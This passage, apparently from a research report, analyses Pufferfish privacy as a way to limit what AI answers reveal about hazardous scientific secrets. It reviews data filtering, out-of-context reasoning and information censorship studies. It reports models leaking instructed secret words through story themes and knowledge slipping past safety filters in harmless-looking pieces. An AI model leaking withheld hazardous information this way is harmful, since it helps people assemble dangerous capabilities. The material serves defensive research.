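
| Number infected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
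|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Alice is well | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
| If Alice is ill | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

The first row can be turned into the second by moving probability from one count to another. All of the 20 percent at zero has to move, and only 7.5 percent fits at one, so some must move two places, but none has to move further. The distance W is the longest move in the best way of doing this, here 2, and the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale W/ε to the true count.

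This is enough because, with Laplace noise of scale W/ε, moving the true answer by W or less changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. No part of the true answer's probability distribution moves by more than W, so the same limit applies to the whole distribution. If the designer instead treated the four people as one group whose records might all change together, the scale would be 4/ε. Song and colleagues prove that, when the secrets are individual people's values, their mechanism never needs more noise than this group method.

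W measures how far probability must move, regardless of how much of it moves. For the harmless fact, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the distance is 1 whether the fact agrees with the secret 60 percent of the time or 90 percent. A designer who underestimates the strength of a link therefore still adds enough noise. Weak links get more noise than they need, since a truthful answer about a 60 percent link leaks only 0.41. But if the designer leaves out the link altogether, the calculated distance is zero and the mechanism adds no noise.

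The calculation has to cover every discriminative pair and every prior. For 64 routes with every pair included, that means 2,016 distances for each prior, and finding the distribution of the true answer under each secret can be slow. *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) still sets the noise by the same kind of transport distance, so computation time remains relevant.

Checking somebody else's mechanism is hard too. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Verifying Pufferfish Privacy in Hidden Markov Models*, represent the possible datasets as hidden states and the mechanism's outputs as observations. They prove that verifying Pufferfish privacy in such models is NP-hard, like the sensitivity check for general Blowfish constraints. They also built a program for small cases and used it to test standard mechanisms after replacing continuous noise with whole-number noise, as a programmer might. The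 simple replacements often broke the privacy guarantee, and one left no privacy at all.

### When distant facts barely matter

To reduce the computation, Song and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the data. Their *Markov Quilt Mechanism* requires a *Bayesian network*, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The designer must know the diagram. The priors in Θ may differ in how strong each link is, but not in where the links are.

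The mechanism takes advantage of the fact that influence often fades with distance. To protect one record, it looks for a set of other records, the *quilt*, that separates the protected record and its near neighbours from everything further away. If an adversary knows the values in the quilt, the remote records give no more information about the protected one. The mechanism then treats the nearby records as a group that might all change together, and subtracts a correction from ε for whatever the quilt itself reveals:

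noise scale = L × (number of nearby records) / (ε − influence on the quilt).

L is the most the true answer can change when one record changes. The *influence* is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the protected record can alter the probability of any set of values in the quilt. A quilt is usable only if the influence is smaller than ε.

A chain of three records shows how the choice works. The records show whether a person is resting or active at three successive moments. A resting person is still resting at the next moment with probability 0.9, and an active person is still active with probability 0.6. The chain starts at its long-run proportions, with an 80 percent chance that the person is resting. The secret is what the person was doing at the middle moment.

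If the person was active then, the chance of activity at the next moment is 0.6. If the person was resting, it is 0.1. The ratio is 6, so the influence on the third record is ln 6, or 1.79. This chain has the same probabilities in reverse, so the influence on the first record is also 1.79, and the influence on both together is ln 36, or 3.58. With L = 1 and ε = 10, the designer can compare the options:

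- with no quilt, all three records are nearby and the scale is 3/10 = 0.30;
- with one end as the quilt, two records are nearby and the scale is 2/(10 − 1.79) = 0.24;
- with both ends as the quilt, only the middle record is nearby and the scale is 1/(10 − 3.58) = 0.16.

The mechanism uses the last option because it needs the least noise. However, ε = 10 allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000, so it protects very little. At ε = 1, the chain is too short for any record to be far enough away. Every influence in it exceeds ε, so the mechanism has to treat all three records as a group and use a scale of 3.

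The method becomes worthwhile for longer chains. Song and colleagues also work through a chain of 100 moments at ε = 1, with two priors in Θ. One prior has the transition probabilities above, but the person is certain to be resting at the start. The eighth moment is the hardest to protect, and its best quilt consists of the third and thirteenth moments. Nine moments count as nearby, the influence on the quilt is about 0.31, and the scale is 9/(1 − 0.31), or about 13. The other prior requires a scale of 10.6, so the mechanism uses 13 to cover both. Treating the whole chain as one group would require a scale of 100. When influence fades in this way, the scale stops growing once the chain is long enough, so relative accuracy improves as records accumulate.

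### The experiments

Song and colleagues first simulated two-state chains of 100 time steps, and let Θ contain every chain whose probabilities of staying in the same state fell within a given range. Narrowing the range, and so shrinking Θ, reduced the error.

They then used activity records from 40 cyclists, 16 older women and 36 overweight women, each observed about every 12 seconds for a week. They aimed to publish the share of time each person spent in each of four activities while hiding what the person was doing at any one moment. Another test used about a million readings of electricity consumption from one household in the Vancouver area, divided into 51 levels. The table gives the errors at ε = 1, summed over all activities or levels. Two genuine sets of shares can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so a larger error means the output is useless.

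| Data | Group method | Markov quilt, approximate | Markov quilt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 2.32 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Older women | 1.79 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Overweight women | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Household electricity | 102.9 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The approximate version replaces the influence with an upper limit that is easy to compute. For the electricity data, it calculated the required noise in 0.06 seconds, compared with 282 seconds for the exact version.

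These results show that a mechanism can hide correlated secrets and still publish accurate results, but only for a very narrow Θ. Searching over many possible chains was too slow for the real datasets, so Song and colleagues used a single prior for each, with transition probabilities estimated from the same data. The guarantee therefore covers one adversary, who holds the correct average probabilities, and does not directly cover someone who knows that a particular cyclist trains every morning at six.

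### Adversaries just outside Θ

Song and colleagues prove that a small mistake about an adversary's beliefs weakens the privacy guarantee by a limited amount. Let Δ be the distance between the adversary's prior and the closest prior in Θ. This distance is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, over all secrets and datasets, between the probabilities that the two priors assign to a dataset given that a secret is true. A mechanism that satisfies the definition at ε for every prior in Θ then satisfies it at ε + 2Δ for this adversary (Theorem 2.4).

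For the harmless fact, the designer assumes 60 percent agreement and calculates a leakage of 0.41. If the adversary assumes 65 percent, the largest ratio between the two priors is 0.40/0.35, so Δ is 0.13 and the theorem limits the leakage to 0.67. The actual leakage is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the adversary assumes 90 percent, the largest ratio is 0.4/0.1, Δ is 1.39, and the limit is 3.2, compared with an actual leakage of 2.2. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the second limit is too high to offer much reassurance. If the adversary is certain of the link, Δ is infinite and the theorem sets no limit, because the designer's prior gives a 40 percent chance to something the adversary thinks impossible.

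Small errors also accumulate in large datasets. If the designer underestimates the probabilities of 1,000 independent facts by 1 percent each, the ratio for the whole dataset can reach 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000. Δ is then about 10, and the theorem allows leakage of up to about ε + 20. The real leakage may be much lower, particularly if the system answers questions about only a few of these facts, but the designer would have to prove that separately.

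### Hedging against a wrong prior

Hedging privacy, the compromise by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that mixes a little of the publisher's own prior into every other, deals with mistakes differently. If f* is the publisher's distribution and α its weight, here 0.001, each prior in Θ has the form

(1 − α) × f(data) + α × f*(data),

where f is any distribution that treats the records as independent draws. One way to understand the mixture is that a rational adversary should give the publisher's view at least a small chance of being right.

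How much the mixture resembles f depends on the evidence. Suppose the publisher correctly thinks that 30 percent of patients have some condition, while an adversary thinks 50 percent do. In a table of ten patients, three of whom are ill, the publisher's distribution makes the data only 2.3 times as likely as the adversary's does. The publisher's distribution started with a weight of 1 to 999, so the mixture is still nearly identical to the adversary's belief and the guarantee covers that adversary. Each further patient raises the likelihood ratio by about 9 percent on average. At 84 patients the two parts of the mixture have equal weight, and at 1,000 the adversary's part is negligible.

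The guarantee then no longer covers someone who insists on 50 percent, but it still covers anyone whose beliefs fit the data better than the publisher's do. A designer worried about hazardous facts would want this coverage because the most dangerous user is the one who understands the subject better than the designer does.

However, the method needs plenty of data. With too few records to show that f* is the better description, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's algorithm always adds noise instead of publishing an exact count. The choice among 64 routes is one fact, so the designer is in a similar position to the hospital with ten patients. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's hedging mechanisms also cover only counts and histograms, and they present the algorithms as a proof of concept.

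### The influence curve

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* proposes a compact way to state correlations, which generalises the Markov quilt to any table of data. For example, if Alice has an infectious disease, her family will probably catch it, her close friends may catch it, and her acquaintances are only slightly more likely to catch it than if she were well. The designer can set aside the b entries most closely tied to Alice and measure how much the rest of the table reveals about her. This measure, a(b), is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which her illness can change the probability of any pattern in the remaining entries. The *influence curve* plots a(b) against b, and it never rises as b increases.

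The curve converts an ordinary differential privacy guarantee into a Pufferfish guarantee. If a mechanism satisfies differential privacy at ε_DP for each single entry, then its Pufferfish leakage is at most

b × ε_DP + a(b),

for whichever b gives the lowest total. The first term treats the b closest entries as a group, and the second accounts for everything outside it. If all entries are independent, a(1) is zero, and the two guarantees have the same ε.

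For a chain with two states, the paper derives an exact formula. With the resting and active probabilities used above, a long chain that starts from its long-run proportions, and a mechanism with ε_DP = 0.05, it gives the following values:

| Entries set aside (b) | Influence of the rest, a(b) | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
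| 9 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The best choice is b = 11, with a leakage of 0.70. A designer who overlooked the correlations would have reported 0.05, and one who treated a chain of 100 entries as a single group would have reported 5.

The curve can also include a margin for error. If the true probability of any pattern, given the secret, might be 20 percent above or below the designer's estimate, the ratio between two such probabilities can be wrong by a factor of as much as 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. Allowing for this adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, to every value of a(b) in the table and raises the leakage from 0.70 to 1.11.

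*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* reports a test of this margin on a dataset of visits to bars, hotels, restaurants and other places in 77 countries. The task was to name the most popular kind of place in each country while hiding where any user was at a given time. The researchers estimated a Markov chain from the first 400 days and tested on the next 100, so the prior did not come from the test data. At a Pufferfish ε of 2, their method was correct in 94.0 percent of cases without the margin and 92.8 percent with it. At ε = 1, the figures were 88.5 and 81.8 percent. At ε = 0.5, accuracy fell from 79.0 to 42.4 percent. The drop makes sense because the margin alone uses 0.41 of the 0.5, leaving little for the answers. Allowing for uncertainty about the prior therefore reduces accuracy most when protection is strict.

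The paper also calculates a curve for ALARM, a network of 37 medical variables and 46 links that experts built for monitoring patients. Here, too, the 20 percent margin changed the curve only slightly. ALARM is a more relevant example for hazardous facts than a chain of locations, because its links represent expert knowledge. But the margin applies to the probability of a whole pattern of entries, where small errors can compound. If the probabilities of 100 independent entries are each off by 1 percent, the probability of the whole pattern can be off by a factor of 2.7, well outside the 20 percent margin.

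A designer could specify the curve directly instead of the priors, so that Θ contains every prior whose influence stays below the curve. If the true curve is higher than the specified one at the chosen b, the leakage exceeds the target by at most the difference between them. For example, if the designer assumed that a(11) was 0.15 and it is actually 1, the leakage is at most 0.85 above the target.

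How much a wrong belief matters also depends on the mechanism. With three harmless facts and truthful answers, the designer who assumed 60 percent agreement instead of 90 calculated a leakage of 1.2 when the true figure was 6.6. If the system instead randomises each answer to satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.5, the influence curve limits the total leakage to 1.7 under the designer's assumption. Under the true 90 percent, the best choice is to set aside the secret and all three facts, which gives a limit of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The noise makes the mistake about the links almost harmless, but the system now answers each harmless question correctly only 62 percent of the time.

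## Why links between scientific facts are hard to state

Adding noise to cover mistakes about links makes answers less accurate, so a designer would much rather state the links correctly. Song and colleagues could estimate the links in their electricity data by counting how often one reading follows another. Nobody can count how often route 17 works in worlds where some textbook fact is true, because we can observe only one world. The designer has to ask experts how scientific facts bear on one another, and there are good reasons to doubt that any group of experts could answer fully.

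### Consequences nobody has drawn

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* describes the attacker in definitions of this kind as a Bayesian reasoner. This is a strong assumption, because the axioms of probability require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. An attacker who is certain of A must therefore be certain of B, however long the proof. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

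Suppose the public literature contains 200 relevant facts, and three of them together imply that route 17 works. An adversary who is certain of all 200 must assign probability 1 to "route 17 works" and 0 to "route 42 works". The Pufferfish inequalities don't apply to an adversary who has ruled out one of the secrets. So if everyone in Θ has read the literature, a system that prints the working route on request satisfies the definition at ε = 0.

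Real readers, by contrast, have to search for the facts that belong together. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three facts from 200, and someone who needed an hour to check each combination would take 150 years to check them all, working nonstop. An answer that names the right three and shows how they fit together saves that person the whole search, even though every statement in it was already in print.

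Language models may also fail to connect facts they know. In a common test, a model knows that B is A's father and that C taught B, and the researcher asks who taught A's father. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine such facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

A secret American project of the 1960s gives some idea of how long a derivation can take. After France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, analysts worried about an unspecified "Nth". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked newly qualified physicists with no weapons background to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. The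 National Security Archive (2025), which has published some of the project's declassified records, reports that three physicists took part and succeeded. Nobody built the weapon, but one of the three recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

If the design followed from the open literature, a logically omniscient reader would already have known it in 1964. The physicists needed about three years of part-time work to derive it, and Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done so, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The Bayesian model leaves out the work of deriving the design, and a helpful question-answering system could save a user much of that work.

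A designer can escape the paradox by choosing priors that are not omniscient. Someone who hasn't done the derivation can spread their belief over the 1.3 million combinations, as they could over the possible values of an uncalculated digit of π. If the designer pairs each combination with every other, Pufferfish limits what an answer reveals about where to look. Research on *logical uncertainty* suggests that such beliefs can be sensible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it computes for longer. But its guarantees concern the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict how much a particular chemist will have worked out by a given date.

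The designer needs to know this because a prior of this kind describes someone who stopped after a certain amount of thinking. A program that checked one combination per second would finish all 1.3 million in 15 days, and its owner would then know the route without the system having answered any questions.

Cryptographers have faced the same problem for decades. An encrypted message and the public key that produced it usually determine the original text, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing time could recover it. Cryptographers therefore promise security only against eavesdroppers with limited computing time. A designer could try to make the same promise for hazardous facts, but cryptographers choose problems that are hard and generate keys at random, whereas nobody has chosen or measured the difficulty of a derivation in chemistry. The adversary would also use the system itself to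 shorten the computation.

### Laws that reach across distance

In the chain of resting and active moments, moments further apart had less influence on each other, so the designer could add enough noise to cover the nearby records and almost ignore the distant ones.

A law of nature can instead connect a secret with many facts in scattered fields, none nearer to it than the others, so there is no neighbourhood to protect. Suppose there are 100 such facts, each of which agrees with the secret 60 percent of the time, and they are independent given the secret. Setting aside any ten leaves 90, whose combined influence is 90 × ln 1.5, or 36.5. Each link looks too weak to worry about, but in a typical case 60 facts agree with the secret and 40 disagree. Truthful answers about all 100 then multiply the odds in favour of the secret's true value by 1.5^20, about 3,300.

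In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use hints in other documents to recover a fact that a developer had removed from its training data. They invented the label "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements, each giving the approximate distance from this place to a well-known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the place, but together they implied that it was Paris. Without being trained on such questions, the models then named the city, its country and a typical local food more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. The reference cities did not have to be near Paris, because three accurate distances are usually enough to fix a point on a map.

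The inference was easier in this test than it would usually be. Each hidden place had about 5,000 hints, all with the same label, whereas real hints about a hazardous fact would rarely be marked as belonging together. When the researchers put up to 200 of the hints into a prompt, without training the model further or having it write out its reasoning, it essentially failed. Treutlein and colleagues call this kind of inference unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so results from 2024 are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

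Their work belongs to a line of experiments that *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces back to 2023. In the earliest experiment, researchers trained a model on a description of a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and the model answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. In a later one, models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related step, in which a model uses facts from earlier in its training to explain the behaviour it observes.

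These experiments all use artificial facts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give a more natural example in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from protein sequences instead of text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained such models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. When the training data included viral proteins, the correlation between predictions for viral proteins and laboratory measurements was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Without any viral proteins in training, the gain was 0.071, 36 percent as much.

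The 95 percent interval for this share runs from 13 to 60 percent, because the test included only 31 sets of viral measurements. The filter also left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the models seem to have learned something about viruses from regularities that hold for proteins in general. (The filter didn't remove the rest for good, since further training on the missing families restored it for under $100.)

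In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) may have met the same interconnectedness when they tried to teach a model false biology. They had a language model rewrite 24,453 documents so that the content was wrong, and mixed the results into the training data. This suppressed the real knowledge no better than leaving the documents out, and it often raised scores on the test of that knowledge. The researchers suspect that the model learned tricks for answering the questions, and that the falsehoods, written one document at a time, did not form a coherent false belief. A Pufferfish designer has to describe a coherent world in which route 42 works, and changing the relevant documents one by one would probably not produce it.

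### Links missing from the designer's list

To specify Θ, the designer needs a list of the facts that bear on the secret. A designer who can't complete the list can still estimate how many facts are missing, using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what fraction of the next catch is marked. Suppose two chemists independently list relevant facts. One lists 40 and the other 50, with 20 in common. The second chemist found half of the first one's facts, which suggests that the second list contains half of all the relevant facts and that there are about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing.

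This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that every link is equally easy to think of. A link known to only a few specialists is likely to be on neither list. If each of the 30 missing facts agrees with the secret 60 percent of the time, truthful answers about them can leak up to 12, and the designer's calculation won't include any of it.

Relevant knowledge also appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens. With documents removed, the largest model did about as well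 on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, but with tokens removed it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The difference suggests that the model had learned a good deal from medical fragments in supposedly non-medical documents. A designer who listed links from the literature on the hazard would miss such fragments.

A complete list of links would itself be dangerous. A policy that lists the candidate routes already reveals part of the secret, and a list of links would also show a reader how to derive the answer. If the list marked six of the 200 public facts as relevant to the process, the reader would have to check 20 combinations of three instead of 1.3 million. At an hour each, the search would take 20 hours instead of 150 years.

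Government reviewers treat such lists as sensitive. The National Security Archive found that when the US Department of Energy released the reports on the Nth Country Experiment, its reviewers blacked out every bibliographical entry for the open publications that the physicists had consulted, although anyone could still have read those publications in a library. Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals a further connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar decision when they published their models and code but withheld the collection of documents that their filter had removed from the training data.

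A designer could hide the important links among decoys. If the list contained the six relevant facts and 54 irrelevant ones, checking all 34,220 combinations of three would take almost four years of continuous work at an hour each. But the decoys work only if the system treats them exactly like the real links, so it would have to add noise to its answers about 54 harmless facts.

### A public record that keeps growing

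Even a complete and well-guarded list would become outdated. Suppose the system truthfully answers a question about a fact, F, before anyone knows that F is related to the process. The answer leaks nothing at the time. Two years later, a paper shows that F agrees with the secret 90 percent of the time, and anyone who kept the old answer can now multiply the odds by 9. The designer can correct Θ for future answers but cannot withdraw the earlier one. The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't expire in this way, because it doesn't depend on what an adversary knows or later learns.

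Slow changes in the scientific record weaken the guarantee only slightly. Song and colleagues proved that an adversary at a distance Δ from the nearest prior in Θ adds at most 2Δ to the leakage. If the largest ratio between current beliefs and those in Θ grows by 1 percent a year, Δ is about 0.1 after ten years, and the limit on leakage rises by about 0.2. A discovery can raise it much more. If the assumed agreement between F and the secret is 50 percent and a published result puts it at 90, Δ jumps to ln 5, or about 1.6, and the limit rises by 3.2. The designer could prepare for discoveries by adding a prior for every link that somebody might establish, but Θ would then come close to containing every possible prior, and the system would have to randomise its answers about almost everything.

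The Livermore physicists compared their position with that of the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. Los Alamos had more people and more experience, but the newcomers could draw on a large technical literature published since 1945. They also knew that a bomb was possible, a valuable hint that the world could learn without a leaked document. A 1945 list of links between facts would have been badly out of date by 1964.

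Protection can also fail because someone else publishes the secret. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had worked from unclassified sources. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. By then, an injunction against one magazine could do little to keep the information secret.

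A model with a search tool can find public information even if its developer removed it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well, as did the unfiltered one. The researchers add that someone with such a search tool could find the page without the model, so the model may not help much. But it could still help by explaining how several pages fit together, so the designer still faces the problem of derivations.

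### Nature as a second source

A hospital may hold the only complete copy of its patients' records, so it can limit what outsiders learn by limiting what it publishes. The developer of a language model cannot limit knowledge of a synthesis route in the same way, because anyone who runs the right experiment can discover it.

The system can also speed up the experiments without leaking anything about the secret under the definition. A user who tests 64 candidate routes one at a time needs 32.5 tests on average. Suppose a general technique lets the user test many candidates together and learn whether the working one is among them. The user can then halve the candidates with each test and needs only six tests. A system that explains this technique gives the same explanation whichever route works, so its leakage is zero. In the earlier calculation, noisy reports on all three settings at ε = 1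 used the whole budget and reduced the average only to 19 tests.

One defence of the guarantee is that it promises only to limit what the system itself adds to a user's knowledge. The same defence applies to differential privacy in the case of the study that raised Mary's insurance premiums. If a user's experiments change only the odds among the routes, the guarantee still covers that user, since it holds for any initial odds short of certainty. But experiments can also show how one fact depends on another, and a user who has discovered such a link may interpret answers in a way that no prior in Θ describes.

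Limiting what the system itself contributes is most valuable when experiments are difficult. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Livermore design was never built. Most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues also failed at the practical work. The developer's position is closer to the hospital's with people like these, because they have few other ways of finding the answer. A well-funded team with its own laboratory has another source, so limiting the system's answers might only delay it.

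### When a hazard hinges on one detail

These difficulties are greatest for secrets that follow from general principles. Some details are arbitrary, like the code of a combination lock, which nobody can work out from the properties of steel. If the first two settings of the fictional process follow from textbook science but the third is arbitrary, the designer could protect the third alone. Θ would then need to describe only the links to that setting, which might be few and weak.

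Suppose the probability of all the system's other possible answers differs by a factor of at most 1.2 between any two options for the third setting. The system can then answer all other questions exactly and leak at most ln 1.2, or 0.18, in total. Answering one direct question about the third setting, with noise at ε = 0.5, raises the limit to 0.68. A user who starts with a 25 percent belief in the right option can then reach at most 40 percent. This still isn't much protection, because anyone with a laboratory can test four options in turn. With 1,000 possible values instead of four, the limit is 0.2 percent, so a local specification suits a detail that is hard to infer and has many possible values.

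The best evidence that some facts cannot be reconstructed from related documents comes from the main experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested their knowledge of biology that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on questions where they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general abilities were not noticeably worse. They also resisted regaining the filtered knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on related scientific text. If hints in the remaining documents had been enough to reconstruct the missing facts, the models should have scored higher.

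O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge, unlike general tendencies such as toxic language, comes from a small subset of training documents. In Pufferfish terms, this would mean that influence fades outside a limited neighbourhood. However, the neighbourhood in their experiment was large, covering one document in twelve, and they chose to remove too much rather than too little. They also deliberately kept their models weak, training them only until the unfiltered version could answer half the questions in a standard test. A more capable model might infer more from the same documents.

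The evidence on model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford and Maiwald and colleagues both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is reassuring if the worry is that larger models will fill in what was missing. But the gap can widen while the filtered models also improve, as the protein models did, and keeping a secret depends on how well the filtered model performs. In the larger protein models, filtering hurt predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. Maiwald and colleagues think this may be because some kinds of prediction carry over better from non-viral proteins. A local specification would be more plausible for knowledge that carries over badly.

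It is also unclear how often a hazard depends on one detail. Frank, the weapons designer, said many people believed after the war that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would disagree. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding was much harder to transfer. If a hazard depends on many separate skills and judgements, protecting one setting withholds only a small part of what an attacker needs.

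A designer could test whether a detail is inferable by giving capable people everything except the detail and seeing whether they can work it out. The Nth Country Experiment was a test of this kind for an entire design. Livermore isolated the physicists from its other staff and allowed them to communicate with their overseers only in writing, so that an overseer's reaction could not reveal that they were on the right track. Their success showed that the information was inferable. Failure would have been much weaker evidence that it was not, since a larger team or a later generation with better computers might still have succeeded. A designer relying on a local specification would therefore have to repeat the test as models improve, and a successful test would produce a written derivation of the secret. Livermore had prepared for that possibility by giving the physicists security clearances,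 because any weapon design they produced would be classified as soon as they wrote it down.

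## Limiting what one answer reveals

Once the designer has written down the secret, its rivals and the set of priors, the system needs a mechanism that turns the model's true answer into one it can safely send. The mechanism can add random errors, refuse to answer, or answer less precisely. Privacy researchers usually add random errors because they mostly publish numbers.

### Noise, refusal and coarser answers

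A number can still be useful after some noise is added to it. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) study software agents that send a patient's laboratory values to an outside diagnostic service. Their program, RootGuard, scales the noise to the range of each value, so one unit of noise equals 0.013 for haemoglobin and 2.67 for triglycerides. In their main test, the scores computed from the noisy values were off by 7.8 percent on average, which may still be close enough to put a patient in the right risk group.

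Free text has no natural scale for noise. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that changing a few words can alter a query's meaning, while changing many can leave it almost the same.

The sentence "the third setting is C" cannot be slightly wrong, because noise can only replace C with another option, which makes the sentence false. With four options, every pair protected and ε = 0.5, randomised response names the right option e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 3) of the time, or 35 percent. The system could honestly warn users of this rate, but a user who guessed at random would already be right 25 percent of the time.

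Errors in prose are also hard to notice. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on science articles with differential privacy at ε = 16. It often predicted the articles' text better than a model fine-tuned without privacy, but a smaller share of the claims in the articles it wrote were correct (53.6 percent against 56.1). The difference is small, and they added the noise during training, not to the answers, but a reader could not have told from the quality of the prose which model was less accurate.

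A refusal contains no falsehood, and it reveals nothing if the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the true answer. In controlled query evaluation, the simple censor's decision did depend on it, so its refusals could leak information. Refusing also leaves honest users without an answer.

A coarser answer is true and still somewhat useful. If a setting can take 1,000 values, the system might reveal only which tenth of the range contains the right one. This is the same compromise as a partitioned policy graph in Blowfish. It is acceptable only if knowing the right tenth does not itself reveal a secret. With four unordered options, the system might answer "C or D", which leaves an adversary with two options to try.

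Telling a model to be vague does not guarantee that it will keep a secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this by giving models a secret word, telling them not to reveal it, and asking for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but the themes often gave it away. One model that was supposed to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader who demolishes furniture. Models with 12 billion or more parameters leaked in this way, but those with 3 and 8 billion did not. Short jokes leaked almost nothing. Having a program pick the coarse answer from a short fixed list would therefore be safer than letting the model compose it freely.

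### Measuring what an answer gives away

The closest existing proposal for hazardous knowledge is *information censorship*, from Glukhov and colleagues. They propose limiting information instead of wording because, in their experiments, knowledge got past a safety filter in harmless-looking pieces.

Their leakage measure, p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀), compares a user's belief in a dangerous answer before the conversation (p₀) with the belief afterwards (p₁). If a question has several dangerous answers, the designer adds up these terms.

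The leakage measure multiplies the logarithm by p₁ because the logarithm alone, though more familiar, gives the same value to very different changes in belief. It is 2.2 both for a user whose belief rises from 10 to 90 percent and for one whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, since each has become nine times as confident. Only the first user has learned anything worth acting on, and multiplying by p₁ gives leakages of 1.98 and 0.02 respectively.

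Because the mechanism may be random, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the replies it might give. They then take the worst case over a specified set of priors, which does the same job as Θ in Pufferfish, and over every question a user could submit. A mechanism meets the standard for one answer if

average leakage ≤ ε, for every prior in the set and every question.

A version for k answers limits the average leakage of all k together.

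### Answering at random

Their mechanism is a form of randomised response. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply, where

t = ε / (worst-case leakage of the unprotected model),

or t = 1 if the worst case is already below ε. The proof is short. An empty reply leaks nothing, because the mechanism decides whether to send it without looking at the answer. A real answer leaks at most the worst case and appears with probability t. The average is therefore at most t times the worst case, which is ε.

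If users in the three-setting example can ask about only one setting at a time, a novice who learns one setting causes a leakage of only 0.09. An adversary who already knows two settings has four candidates left. Learning the third raises their belief in the right route from 25 to 100 percent, a leakage of ln 4, or 1.39. This is the worst case if the designer considers only these kinds of user.

Suppose the designer sets a total limit of 1 and divides it equally among 20 answers. Each answer then has a limit of 0.05, and t is 0.05/1.39, or about 3.6 percent, so the system refuses more than 96 percent of the questions.

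Even so, a total of 1 is not strict, because the adversary who lacks only the third setting has just 1.39 left to learn. A mechanism that revealed this setting with probability 72 percent, and otherwise revealed nothing, would have an average leakage of 1. To keep the probability of full disclosure below 1 percent over 20 answers, the designer would have to lower the total to about 0.014, and the system would then answer one question in 2,000.

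The worst case is also hard to establish. In this example, users can only ask about a single setting. If they could ask for the whole route, the worst case would be a novice who learns it in one reply, a leakage of 4.16, and t would fall to 1.2 percent. For a real model, the designer would have to consider everything that anyone might type, and the theorem gives no method for finding the worst case. If the designer underestimates it, the leakage rises only in proportion to the error. A designer who overlooked the adversary with two settings, and took 0.35 as the worst case, would set t at 14 percent, and the leakage to that adversary would be 0.2 per answer instead of 0.05.

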